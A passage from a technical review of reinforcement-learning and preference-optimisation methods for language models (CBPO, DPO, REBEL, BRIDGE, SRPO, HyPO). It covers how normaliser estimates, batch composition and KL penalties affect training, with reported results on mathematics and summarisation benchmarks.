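CBPO also fits each log-ratio separately, whereas DPO fits only the difference between two. In Song and colleagues' example with three responses, the faulty policy puts both stored responses 0.1 below their targets, so CBPO's loss would penalize the error, which DPO's loss does not. But if the estimate of $\log Z$ were 0.1 too high, both targets would be 0.1 too low, and the faulty policy would fit them perfectly.

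### Where the generator still matters

The loss for a response does not depend on which model wrote it. If GPT-4 and the policy write the same answer, both copies have the same target. Developers therefore don't need the generator's probabilities or an importance ratio.

The total loss still depends on the generators, because they determine which responses the policy learns from and how often each appears. CBPO keeps all its responses in one buffer and samples them uniformly, so a response with ten copies counts ten times as much as a response with one.

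These counts would not affect the solution if the policy could match every target exactly. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out that, with the correct normaliser, the optimal policy has zero loss on any collection of responses. For a related loss on single tokens, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that zero loss identifies the optimal policy if the data cover the possible choices and the model can represent that policy. In Yao and colleagues' example, a policy-gradient loss favoured the most common action in the data. Exact fitting would make the best action the most probable if all three actions start out equally likely.

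A real model cannot match every target. An update that brings one response closer to its target may move another further away, and the responses that appear more often then have more influence on the compromise.

### Earlier ways to handle the normaliser

CBPO belongs to a family of regression losses that differ mainly in how they handle the normaliser. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, eliminated it by subtraction, as DPO does. Their method takes two scored responses to the same prompt and minimises

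$$\left[\frac1\eta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\right]^2,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round and $\eta$ controls how far it may move. The policy $\pi_t$ writes $y$, while $y'$ can come from the same policy or from a stored dataset. REBEL could therefore already combine the two kinds of data, but its targets change every round because $\pi_t$ does.

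*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRO, a method for training on single responses that users have marked with a thumbs up or down. Because there is no second response to subtract, DRO trains a second network to predict $\beta\log Z(x)$ for each prompt. The rest of the loss is the same as CBPO's, apart from a constant factor. On UltraFeedback, DRO outperformed KTO, another method for unpaired ratings, with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

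Richemond and colleagues also explain why an accurate normaliser matters more for stored responses. An error in the normaliser gives every response to a prompt the same extra push. These pushes cancel on average for the current policy's own responses but generally not for stored ones, so the error biases the policy towards or away from the stored text.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* replaced the second network with samples from the reference model, then fitted the policy to fresh responses. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) applied a similar loss to responses from a slightly outdated copy of the policy, which also served as the reference model. CBPO applies the loss to a persistent collection of responses from all these sources.

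### Results on mathematics problems

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on 16,254 mathematics problems. Each starting model also served as the reference model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote the offline demonstrations, which were two correct solutions and one incorrect solution to every problem. The reference model wrote 24 responses per problem to estimate the normaliser, and the policy wrote another 16 during training.

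The tests used 842 problems from four benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts, averaged over the benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the correct demonstrations.

| Method | Source of the training responses | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Correct demonstrations | 36.82 | 61.53 |
| Offline DPO | Correct and incorrect responses in pairs | 37.03 | 61.87 |
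| CBPO-Offline | Demonstrations, reference model | 38.30 | 62.74 |
| DAPO | Current policy | 41.37 | 66.65 |
| CBPO-OnPolicy | Current policy | 41.84 | 68.45 |
| CBPO-OffPolicy | Reference model, current and earlier policies | 42.69 | 69.27 |
| BRIDGE | Correct demonstrations, current policy | 43.10 | 70.47 |
| CBPO-Unified | All of these sources | 44.57 | 72.81 |

CBPO with all sources scored highest on every benchmark, at both model sizes. BRIDGE, which came second, adjusts the influence of the demonstrations during training. With the smaller model, CBPO-Unified took 119 GPU-hours, about as long as DAPO, while BRIDGE took 143.

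Cheng and colleagues repeated the main runs with five random seeds, and the averages varied by about 0.02 points, which is surprisingly small. On AIME25, the smallest benchmark, scores varied by 0.05 or 0.06 points, less than the 0.10 points that one answer out of 960 is worth. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) also used 32 attempts per problem, and its AIME25 scores varied by 0.7 points between seeds. Gaps of a few tenths of a point in Cheng and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence.

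### Where the gain came from

The usual alternative to CBPO is SFT on the correct demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning on fresh responses. Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.24 with DAPO as the second stage, 2.33 points below its score with CBPO and all sources. Cheng and colleagues added the sources one at a time, which shows where the difference arose.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
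|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DAPO | 42.24 | – |
| CBPO on correct demonstrations and fresh responses | 42.37 | +0.13 |
| Incorrect demonstrations added | 42.70 | +0.33 |
| Reference-model responses added | 43.08 | +0.38 |
| Responses from all earlier rounds kept | 44.57 | +1.49 |

Changing the method made almost no difference when the sources of data stayed the same. This was also true without fresh responses, where CBPO trained only on correct demonstrations scored 36.95 and SFT scored 36.81. BRIDGE also used only correct demonstrations and fresh responses, and it scored 43.10, higher than CBPO's 42.37 with those sources. CBPO scored higher than BRIDGE only when it trained on more kinds of data. Its practical benefit is that one loss can use these extra responses.

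Most of the gain came from keeping responses from earlier rounds. In single runs, accuracy was 43.07 when the buffer kept only the latest round, 43.30 with four rounds, 43.60 with 16 and 44.56 with all of them. But each round covers 512 problems, so 16 rounds contain the policy's answers to only half the training set. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having answers to more problems in the buffer at once. A buffer of 32 rounds, enough to cover nearly every problem once, would help separate this effect from the benefit of older answers.

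Old responses may also counteract forgetting. Cheng and colleagues divided responses more than 16 updates old into those far from their targets and those close to them. About 75% of the distant ones were correct, compared with 38% of the close ones. This suggests that the policy had become less likely to give some answers it had previously got right. Replaying the distant ones led to higher accuracy.

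The quality of the demonstrations mattered too, even though the formula for the target does not depend on who wrote them. On a subset of 8,724 problems, Cheng and colleagues varied the model that wrote the demonstrations but kept two correct solutions and one incorrect one per problem. Accuracy rose from 42.80 with demonstrations from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 44.31 with those from a 32-billion-parameter model. Combining demonstrations from three models gave 44.98, but that run also used three times as many demonstrations.

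The kind of mistake in an incorrect solution also mattered. Without incorrect demonstrations, CBPO scored 43.16. Adding one nearly correct solution per problem raised this to 45.18, while adding one clearly invalid solution lowered it to 42.64.

### How well can sampling estimate the normaliser?

The estimate $\hat Z$ is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, so the targets tend to be too high. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K$. It can be large for hard problems, because with $\beta=0.2$ one correct answer adds as much to the normaliser as 90 readable wrong answers.

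Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and otherwise gives readable wrong answers. The true value of $\log Z$ is 1.14. If we sample 24 responses, there is a 79% chance that none is correct, and the estimate is then 0.50. If one is correct, the estimate is 2.05. On average the estimate is 0.29 too low, which corresponds to target probabilities about a third too high. Hard problems are common in this training set. For 37% of the problems, at most one of the 24 reference responses was correct.

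Cheng and colleagues varied the number of responses used for the estimate while keeping the training responses the same. Accuracy was 42.36 with 8 responses, 44.15 with 16, 44.56 with 24 and 45.27 with 32. With 8 responses, CBPO had almost no advantage over SFT followed by DAPO.

The reference samples also use part of the generation budget. With 40 responses per problem, using 32 for the reference model and 8 for the policy gave 42.26, compared with 44.56 for the usual split of 24 and 16. The run with the 32 and 8 split also started updating the policy later, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the split.

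### Rewards instead of preferences

CBPO needs a numerical reward for every response, but a human preference label only identifies the better of two. A developer could assign rewards to the chosen and rejected responses, as MBPO does, but the scale of those rewards would matter, unlike in GRPO. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the targets as dividing $\beta$ by ten. The scale would also matter if a reward model supplied the rewards.

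Almost all the evidence for CBPO comes from mathematics with a verifier. In one small test, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on general requests with a learned reward model. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2, the win rate rose from 2.8% to 8.1% with CBPO and to 7.5% with PPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, CBPO scored 6.91 out of 10 and PPO 6.35. The models trained on mathematics did not improve at coding, following instructions or answering science questions, where their scores fell by at most 0.51 points.

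### One stage or two?

CBPO trains on demonstrations and fresh responses at the same time. Whether this works better than SFT followed by reinforcement learning is disputed.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Two-Stage Training* that simply adding the two objectives can hurt performance. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 8,500 mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks. Training on the sum of the two objectives gave an average score of 40.1, compared with 42.9 for reinforcement learning alone and 45.5 for the two-stage method.

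The paper's own method, BRIDGE, scored 49.9. At each step, the main model learns from both the demonstrations and the rewards, while an auxiliary copy learns only from the rewards. BRIDGE also trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to increase the main model's reward relative to the copy's. This favours learning from the demonstrations in ways that also raise the reward. Without the adapter's objective, the score fell to 40.3.

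Limozin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about joint training after correcting two software bugs. One, in the widely used training library DeepSpeed, had discarded much of the gradient during SFT, and the other had given some tokens too much weight. Several papers had compared their joint methods with this weakened SFT. Fixing both bugs raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's SFT score from 48.3 to 54.0 on a set of six benchmarks.

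With sound SFT, the two-stage method scored 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best of five joint methods. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 43.7 on five benchmarks, compared with 21.5 for the best joint method. Llama rarely solved the problems at first, so its fresh responses earned few rewards. After SFT, however, it started reinforcement learning with about 60% of the maximum reward.

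Limozin and colleagues did not test BRIDGE or CBPO. Chen and colleagues used verl, a training library without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug cannot explain BRIDGE's lead. But the SFT stage might still have been weak because its learning rate was too low. Limozin and colleagues found that another group's SFT settings, including a learning rate ten times lower than theirs, lowered the score by 5.5 points. Chen and colleagues report a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, and Cheng and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for each method they compared. Both are far below the $5\times10^{-5}$ that worked well for Limozin and colleagues. The best rate depends on the model and the batch size, so this is only a possible weakness.

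Cheng and colleagues' results also provide little evidence that training on both sources at once is better in itself. Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.71 after SFT followed by CBPO on fresh responses, and 42.37 after joint CBPO on correct demonstrations and fresh responses. Limozin and colleagues suggest that joint training might still help a model that has already had proper SFT, but they found no test of this in the papers they examined.

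## How much does each source count in a batch?

Any method that trains on stored and fresh responses together gives each source some weight, even if its formula has no weighting coefficient. Without one, the balance depends on the sizes of the two datasets, the number of responses per prompt and how the program averages the loss.

MBPO, the method in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, draws batches of 16 prompts at random from 10,000 stored pairs and about 2,000 prompts with 16 fresh responses each. An average batch therefore has 13.3 stored pairs and 2.7 prompts with fresh responses, which makes 26.7 stored responses and 42.7 fresh ones.

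### Prompts, responses or tokens

MBPO averages within each prompt before it adds the prompts together. Every prompt counts equally, so the stored pairs have 83% of the weight. If the program averaged over all the responses in the batch instead, the stored pairs would have 38%. Raising the number of fresh responses per prompt to 32 would reduce that share to 24%, but it would stay at 83% under MBPO's rule.

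DAPO uses a third rule, which averages over all the tokens in the batch, so long responses count for more than short ones. The table shows the weight of the stored pairs when the fresh responses are short answers and when they are long chains of reasoning, assuming the stored responses average 100 tokens.

| What counts equally | Fresh responses of 10 tokens | Fresh responses of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
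| Each prompt | 83% | 83% |
| Each response | 38% | 38% |
| Each token | 86% | 11% |

Under the token rule, the balance also shifts as the policy's responses get longer or shorter. If the fresh responses grew from 500 to 1,000 tokens during training, the stored pairs' share would fall from 11% to 6% without any change to the data or settings. Length has some influence in MBPO too, because the log-probability of a longer response adds more terms to the gradient.

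These are averages, and individual batches vary a good deal because the draw is random. About one batch in 18 contains no fresh responses. Stored pairs make up 65% of the responses when the batch has one fresh prompt and 22% when it has five.

A developer who wanted the two sources to count equally by prompt could draw each fresh prompt five times as often or multiply its loss by five. Both give the same gradient on average. The first requires five times as much text generation, while the second makes the updates noisier because a few prompts account for half of the total weight.

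### How solved prompts lose weight

So far the calculation has assumed that every response pushes equally hard, but in GRPO the push is proportional to the advantage.

Suppose a share $p$ of a group is correct, and correct responses earn 2 and incorrect ones 0. The mean reward is $2p$ and the standard deviation is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{2-2p}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{incorrect}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

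The average size of an advantage in the group, ignoring its sign, is then

$$p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}+(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}=2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This is twice the factor in Wu and colleagues' version of the GRPO gradient. It is always 1 for a stored pair, but for a fresh group it is 1 only when successes and failures are evenly split. The next table shows the earlier weights multiplied by these averages, assuming that every fresh prompt has the same success rate.

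| Correct responses out of 16 | Average size of an advantage | Stored pairs' share, prompts equal | Stored pairs' share, responses equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 83% | 38% |
| 12 | 0.87 | 85% | 42% |
| 15 | 0.48 | 91% | 56% |
| 16 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Stored pairs therefore gain influence as the policy solves the fresh prompts, although no setting has changed. Their own gradient does not grow, but it makes up a larger share of the total as the fresh part shrinks. Many developers also use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, so steps in the direction of the stored pairs can become larger too.

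The formula is symmetric, so prompts that the policy almost never solves also have little weight. A group with one correct response in 16 has the same average of 0.48 as a group with 15. As the policy improved on a set of hard prompts, stored pairs would first lose influence and later regain it. The balance also depends on how accuracy is spread across prompts. If a policy always solves three quarters of the prompts and never solves the rest, it is right 75% of the time, but every fresh advantage is zero.

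The stored pairs' share also depends on the version of the standard deviation. The MBPO formula does not specify one, but MBPO's developers used PyTorch, which defaults to the version that shrinks a stored pair's advantages to ±0.71. At an even split, this would lower the stored pairs' share from 83% to 79% if prompts count equally, and from 38% to 31% if responses do.

Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. The average advantage size is then $4p(1-p)$ for rewards of 2 and 0, so fresh prompts lose weight even faster, falling to 0.75 at 12 correct responses and 0.23 at 15. But without the division, the reward scale can be used to balance stored pairs against fresh responses. Giving the chosen response in a stored pair a reward of 1 instead of 2 would halve the pair's influence.

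### Fixing each source at one half

One way to stop this drift is to compute a separate loss for each source and give each loss a fixed weight. Tan and Li (2025), in *Improving DAPO from a Mixed-Policy Perspective*, propose this for responses from the current policy and from a well-trained guiding model. They normalise rewards and average over tokens separately for each source, then weight the two objectives equally, so longer responses from one source can't reduce the other's weight.

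The halves are equal only in name, because the guiding model's half contains another factor. For each of its tokens, let $x$ be the policy's probability divided by the guiding model's. The objective passes this ratio through $f(x)=x/(x+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. In the gradient, the token's advantage is therefore multiplied by

$$x f'(x)=\frac{\gamma x}{(x+\gamma)^2}.$$

The corresponding factor for the policy's own tokens is 1 at the first update. With $\gamma=0.01$, the guiding model's factor is about 0.01 when both models give a token the same probability, 0.08 when the policy's probability is a tenth of the guiding model's, and 0.25 when it is a hundredth. The factor never exceeds 0.25 for any $\gamma$. If the advantages are equally large in both halves of the batch, the guiding model's responses have at most 20% of the weight, and about 1% once the models agree.

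The gradient contains both $f'(x)$ and the ratio itself, so a tiny ratio cancels the effect of a large $f'(x)$. At a ratio of 0.0001, the combined factor is about 0.01. This contradicts Tan and Li's argument that the function produces large steps early in training because $f'(x)$ is close to $1/\gamma$ when the ratio is tiny.

Separate normalisation also has a drawback. When a strong guiding model solves a prompt every time, its answers all get advantages of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them, even if the policy always fails on that prompt. If the guiding model is right 15 times out of 16, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.26.

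The paper's second method partly addresses this. DAPO drops prompts whose responses all receive the same reward. Tan and Li propose to reuse the policy's zero-reward responses by normalising them together with the guiding model's responses. Adding 16 failed responses to the group in the last example raises the advantage of each correct answer from 0.26 to 1.06. The other half of the objective then contains only responses with positive rewards. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, those responses all have the same reward, so that half gives no signal.

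Both methods require the user to choose $\gamma$ and the numbers of responses, and Tan and Li report no experiments with either method. Their proof that the mixture has the right optimum is also incomplete. They assume that the total gradient is zero only when the gradient of each half is zero, but the two gradients can also cancel each other.

### Letting failures set the shares

A method can let the policy's results determine the shares instead of fixing them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*. Their method, SRPO, applies two training signals to responses that the current policy has just generated. It uses no offline pairs, but like methods that do, it must balance two losses in one batch.

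A GRPO loss trains the model on its correct responses. A self-distillation loss trains it on an incorrect response if it has also written a correct one to the same prompt. This second loss moves the model's next-token probabilities on the incorrect response towards those it gives when it is also shown the correct response as a hint. The program sums both losses and divides by the total number of tokens, so each loss counts in proportion to the tokens it covers.

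No coefficient sets the mixture, and its composition changes with the failure rate. A higher failure rate doesn't always increase self-distillation's share, because a prompt on which every response fails provides no hint, and its responses go to GRPO, where their advantages are zero. If each of the eight responses in a group is correct with the same probability and all have equal length, self-distillation covers 47% of the tokens at a 10% success rate, 65% at 25%, 50% at 50% and 10% at 90%.

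Li and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed mixture in which every response received both signals, with a weight of 0.9 on the GRPO advantage and 0.1 on the self-distillation advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B on four sets of science questions and one set of tool-use tasks. The table gives the average of the highest accuracies reached within each training time.

| Training | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
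|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Self-distillation alone | 64.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Fixed mixture | 67.2 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Routing by outcome | 66.5 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Routing, with more weight on confident hints | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |

The fixed mixture was slightly ahead of routing after an hour but stopped improving by the fifth hour, and routing finished 3.3 points higher. The difference may not come from the changing shares, because routing also keeps self-distillation away from correct responses. In a separate test on chemistry questions, self-distillation on correct responses alone lowered accuracy and made training unstable. Testing a fixed mixture that applies self-distillation only to failed responses would separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues also tested only one pair of fixed weights.

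The last row of the table adds a weight to each self-distillation token, which is larger when the model is more certain of its prediction with the hint. These weights average 1, so they change how much each token counts without changing the proportion of tokens that the loss covers. SRPO still requires tuning of settings such as the strength of this weighting and the learning rate. GRPO worked best at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and self-distillation at $10^{-5}$, so Li and colleagues chose $5\times10^{-6}$ as a compromise.

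### Changing the shares on a schedule

A developer can also schedule the drift. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a schedule in robotics to transfer human preferences from old tasks to a new one. People label 100 pairs of robot movements for each old task. On the new task, the robot collects fresh pairs, and the method labels each by matching it to similar old pairs. The method then trains a reward model on the fresh pairs and uses that model to train the robot's policy.

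The labels are less reliable for movements unlike those in the old data. Wang and colleagues therefore split the fresh pairs into familiar and unfamiliar ones, according to how well a network trained on the old pairs can reconstruct them. The unfamiliar pairs' share of a batch at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\alpha(t)=0.2+0.8\cdot\frac{1-\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}.$$

The share starts at 20%, reaches 32% after a quarter of training, 60% at the midpoint and 88% after three quarters, and ends at 100%. The starting share is the main setting to tune.

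The cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar pairs changes along with the share. At the start, a pair counts as familiar if its reconstruction error is below those of the 20% of old pairs with the highest errors. By the midpoint, it must be below those of the highest 60%. A pair can therefore change groups even if its error stays the same.

A group's share of the batch also differs from its share of the loss, because a second rule gives less weight to pairs with large errors. A pair with the average error of the old data gets a factor of 0.37, and one with three times that error gets 0.05. If 0.05 were typical of the unfamiliar pairs at the midpoint and 0.37 of the rest, and the labels were otherwise equally certain, the unfamiliar pairs would make up 60% of the batch but only 17% of the loss.

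When Wang and colleagues replaced the sampling rule with random draws, using five random seeds, performance fell only slightly at closing a drawer or a window. It fell more at stacking cubes and simulated walking, where the old tasks gave less guidance about the movements that mattered. Random draws remove both the schedule and the preference for certain pairs within each group, so the test supports the whole sampling rule rather than the schedule alone. They did not compare the rule with a constant share.

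### Drawing from a growing buffer

CBPO, the method of Cheng and colleagues, draws uniformly from its buffer, so each source's share of a batch depends on what the buffer contains at the time rather than on preset shares or a schedule. As the policy adds its own responses during training, the share of demonstrations falls from 11% to 7%, and the share of the initial model's responses falls from 89% to 56%.

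Older responses also have more chances to be drawn. Each of the 1,280 updates draws 2,048 responses from a buffer that grows from about 439,000 to 699,000. On average, a response in the buffer from the start is drawn 4.7 times, and one that the policy writes halfway through is drawn about twice. Over the whole run, about 70% of the draws are initial-model responses, 9% are demonstrations and 21% are responses that the policy wrote during training. Very few come from the current model, because each round of sampling adds only 2,048 responses to the buffer. An update includes only six to ten responses from the latest round.

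This imbalance seems to have mattered little. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with four sampling rules while keeping the numbers of generated responses and updates the same.

| What the sampling rule balances | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Responses (the usual rule) | 44.56 | 68.72 |
| Prompts | 44.51 | 68.72 |
| Sources | 44.52 | 67.45 |
| Ages of the policy's responses | 44.49 | 68.67 |

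Balancing the sources split each update equally among demonstrations, initial-model responses, the latest round and earlier rounds. This raised the latest round's share from less than half a percent to 25%, but accuracy changed by only 0.04 points. The lower figure in the last column comes mainly from solving one fewer problem on each of two small benchmarks. Each rule was run only once, but any large effect of the proportions should have been visible.

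The amount of fresh data had a much larger effect. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the number of responses the policy generated per prompt while keeping the number of updates fixed. Accuracy rose from 42.15 with eight responses to 44.56 with 16, 45.81 with 24 and 46.43 with 32. This gain probably came from having more distinct responses to learn from, rather than from the increase in their share of the final buffer from 23% to 54%. Balancing by source raised the share of the policy's own responses to half without adding new ones, and it brought no gain.

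This tolerance may be specific to CBPO, where extra copies of a response have less effect as the response nears its target. MBPO's push on a stored pair does not weaken, so the pair's share of the batch should matter more.

### One shared loss or a separate term

Song, Zhang and colleagues compared a shared average with a separately weighted term in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026). Their fixed data were ordinary training texts, including worked solutions, with no rejected responses. Their fresh data were the policy's own responses, rewarded 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect.

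Both kinds of data use the same loss, which raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to a weight. Tokens in the fixed texts have a weight of 1. If a share $p$ of a group of fresh responses is correct, each correct response has a weight of $1/p$ and each incorrect one has a weight of 0. For example, if four of 16 responses are correct, each of those four has a weight of 4. The average weight in a group is therefore 1 whenever at least one response is correct, so fresh prompts keep the same nominal weight as the policy learns to solve them. Their actual effect still shrinks, because when every response is correct, the policy is only imitating its own samples and the updates cancel on average.

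Let $N_R$ and $N_D$ be the summed losses on fresh responses and fixed texts, and $T_R$ and $T_D$ their numbers of tokens. $T_R$ includes the tokens of failed responses. The two ways of combining the losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{shared}}=\frac{N_R+wN_D}{T_R+T_D},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{separate}}=\frac{N_R}{T_R}+\alpha\,\frac{N_D}{T_D}.$$

Rewriting the shared loss in terms of the two averages makes its hidden coefficient visible:

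$$\mathcal L_{\text{shared}}=\frac{T_R}{T_R+T_D}\left[\frac{N_R}{T_R}+w\,\frac{T_D}{T_R}\,\frac{N_D}{T_D}\right].$$

The shared loss gives the fixed data a relative weight of $wT_D/T_R$. If the fresh responses double in length, this weight halves. In the separate loss, $\alpha$ stays the same. Adding more fixed texts makes their average less noisy but doesn't increase its weight.

Song and colleagues tested both losses on a model with 124 million parameters, trained to solve puzzles about which person lives on which floor. Each update used 512 fresh responses and between 4 and 64 worked solutions, with $w=1$ in the shared loss and $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 or, in some runs, 1 in the separate one. The shared loss reached the highest final accuracy on puzzles with eight or nine people and on puzzles with 12, a size not used in training, but the separate loss often did better on puzzles with ten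 or 11. The best $\alpha$ varied with the starting model and the number of worked solutions, so the separate loss needed more tuning.

The comparison changed both the averaging method and the weight of the fixed data. If all responses had the same length, the shared loss would give the worked solutions a relative weight between 0.008 and 0.125, depending on how many there were. Most of the separate losses therefore gave them much more weight. A closer test would set $\alpha$ to the average of $T_D/T_R$ in a matching run with the shared loss, so that only the drift differed.

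With a shared loss, the developer must still choose how much fixed data to add. In a second experiment, Song and colleagues trained a model with 760 million parameters on mathematics problems and mixed in general text, mathematics and code. They set this fixed data's share of the tokens in advance. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the change in loss on unseen text of the same kind as the fixed data. A negative change is an improvement.

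| Share of fixed data | Change in loss on similar text | Mathematics | Coding | SciQ, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 12.2 | 16.5 | 51.0 |
| 0% | +0.074 | 24.8 | 20.3 | 50.2 |
| 0.1% | −0.015 | 24.5 | 19.6 | 54.6 |
| 0.5% | −0.087 | 24.3 | 16.5 | 62.0 |
| 2% | −0.127 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 67.0 |
| 5% | −0.147 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 65.1 |

One token of fixed text in a thousand was enough to stop the model from getting worse at predicting such text, and one in 200 removed the whole gain in coding. A source's influence can thus be much larger than its share of the tokens. A likely reason is that every token of fixed text pushes the model towards that text, while failed fresh responses don't push the model at all and the pushes from successful ones partly cancel.

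The actual shares may have differed from the planned ones. Song and colleagues converted each percentage into a number of texts using average lengths measured before training, and did not adjust that number when the length of the policy's responses changed.

They also varied the timing while keeping the planned average share at 0.5%. A constant share gave a coding accuracy of 16.5% and improved the loss on similar text by 0.087. A share that started at 2% and fell to zero by the midpoint gave 18.9% in coding and almost the same accuracy in mathematics, but the loss improved by only 0.063. A share that rose from zero to 1% gave almost the same results as the constant share, with 16.3% in coding and a loss improvement of 0.087.

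## What does the penalty for leaving the reference model do?

The make-up of a batch determines how strongly each source changes the policy. The penalty for leaving the reference model is meant to limit these changes, but its effect depends on which responses it is measured on. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Averaging the same logarithm over other responses gives a different number, and penalizing that number may not restrain the policy at all.

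In the multiplication example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ gives them 0.53, 0.18 and 0.29. The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, 0.32. Averaged over the reference model's responses, it is −0.33. Averaged over a stored pair of A and B, it is −0.03, almost zero, although the policy has more than doubled A's probability.

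DPO has no separate penalty. Its $\beta$ multiplies the log-ratios of the two stored responses, so with a larger $\beta$ they can differ less and still reach a given margin. For a margin of 2, they must differ by 2 if $\beta=1$ and by 40 if $\beta=0.05$. This limits how far training separates A from B, but it doesn't limit how much the probability of C changes, as in the earlier counterexample with three responses. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.075, 0.025 and 0.90 has the same DPO loss as the optimal one, despite a KL divergence of 0.84.

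### HyPO: a penalty on fresh responses

Song and colleagues designed HyPO to restrain responses like C. Each update has four steps.

1. Draw stored pairs and compute the ordinary DPO loss on them.
2. Draw prompts from the same dataset and let the current policy answer them. Nobody labels or scores these answers.
3. Compute each answer's log-ratio to the reference model and use it to weight the answer's log-probability.
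4. Add the two losses and update the policy.

Written as a loss to minimise, the sum is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The stop-gradient, sg, makes the program treat the log-ratio as a constant when it computes the gradient. The update lowers the probability of answers that the policy gives more often than the reference model does (positive log-ratio) and raises the probability of answers it gives less often (negative log-ratio). For the policy that gives C 90% of the time, an average step of size 1 on the second term (with $\lambda=1$) lowers C's raw score by 0.23 and raises A's by 0.14 and B's by 0.10. The DPO term then has to keep B below A.

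Leaving out the stop-gradient and differentiating the log-ratio itself removes the penalty, as Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. A change in the policy affects the KL divergence by changing both the log-ratios and the chances of sampling each response. Differentiating the log-ratio captures only the first effect, which averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so it contributes only noise. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, the KL divergence grew under this version. The stop-gradient form captures the second effect and gives the correct gradient on average.

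The coefficient $\beta$ scales the margin on stored pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on fresh responses. Song and colleagues derive $\lambda$ from the constrained problem of fitting the stored pairs while keeping the KL divergence below $2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ bounds the learned reward. Since $R'$ is unknown in practice, they tune $\lambda$ instead.

The summarisation experiments used $\beta=0.05$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$ of only 0.0001. At the start, DPO multiplies the gradient on a stored pair by $0.05\times0.5=0.025$, and this weight falls to 0.006 once the margin reaches 2. To reduce noise, HyPO samples two answers per prompt and subtracts each one's log-ratio from the other's. If the two log-ratios differ by 50, the penalty's gradient has a weight of $0.0001\times50=0.005$. The penalty is therefore negligible at first and becomes comparable to the DPO term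 only after the policy has moved far from the reference model.

### What HyPO gained

The summarisation experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. Song and colleagues first trained two Pythia models to imitate human summaries, then trained them for one pass on about 93,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 judged summaries of 600 posts. The table gives means over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

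| Model | Method | Win rate, % | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO achieved a higher win rate and a lower divergence from the reference model than DPO at both model sizes, although the smaller model's gain in win rate is only about twice its standard error. Even with the penalty, the policy still moves far from the reference model. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger HyPO model's divergence of 49 means that it gives the tokens it generates, on a geometric average, at least 2.5 times the probability that the reference model does. For DPO, the ratio is at least 3.7.

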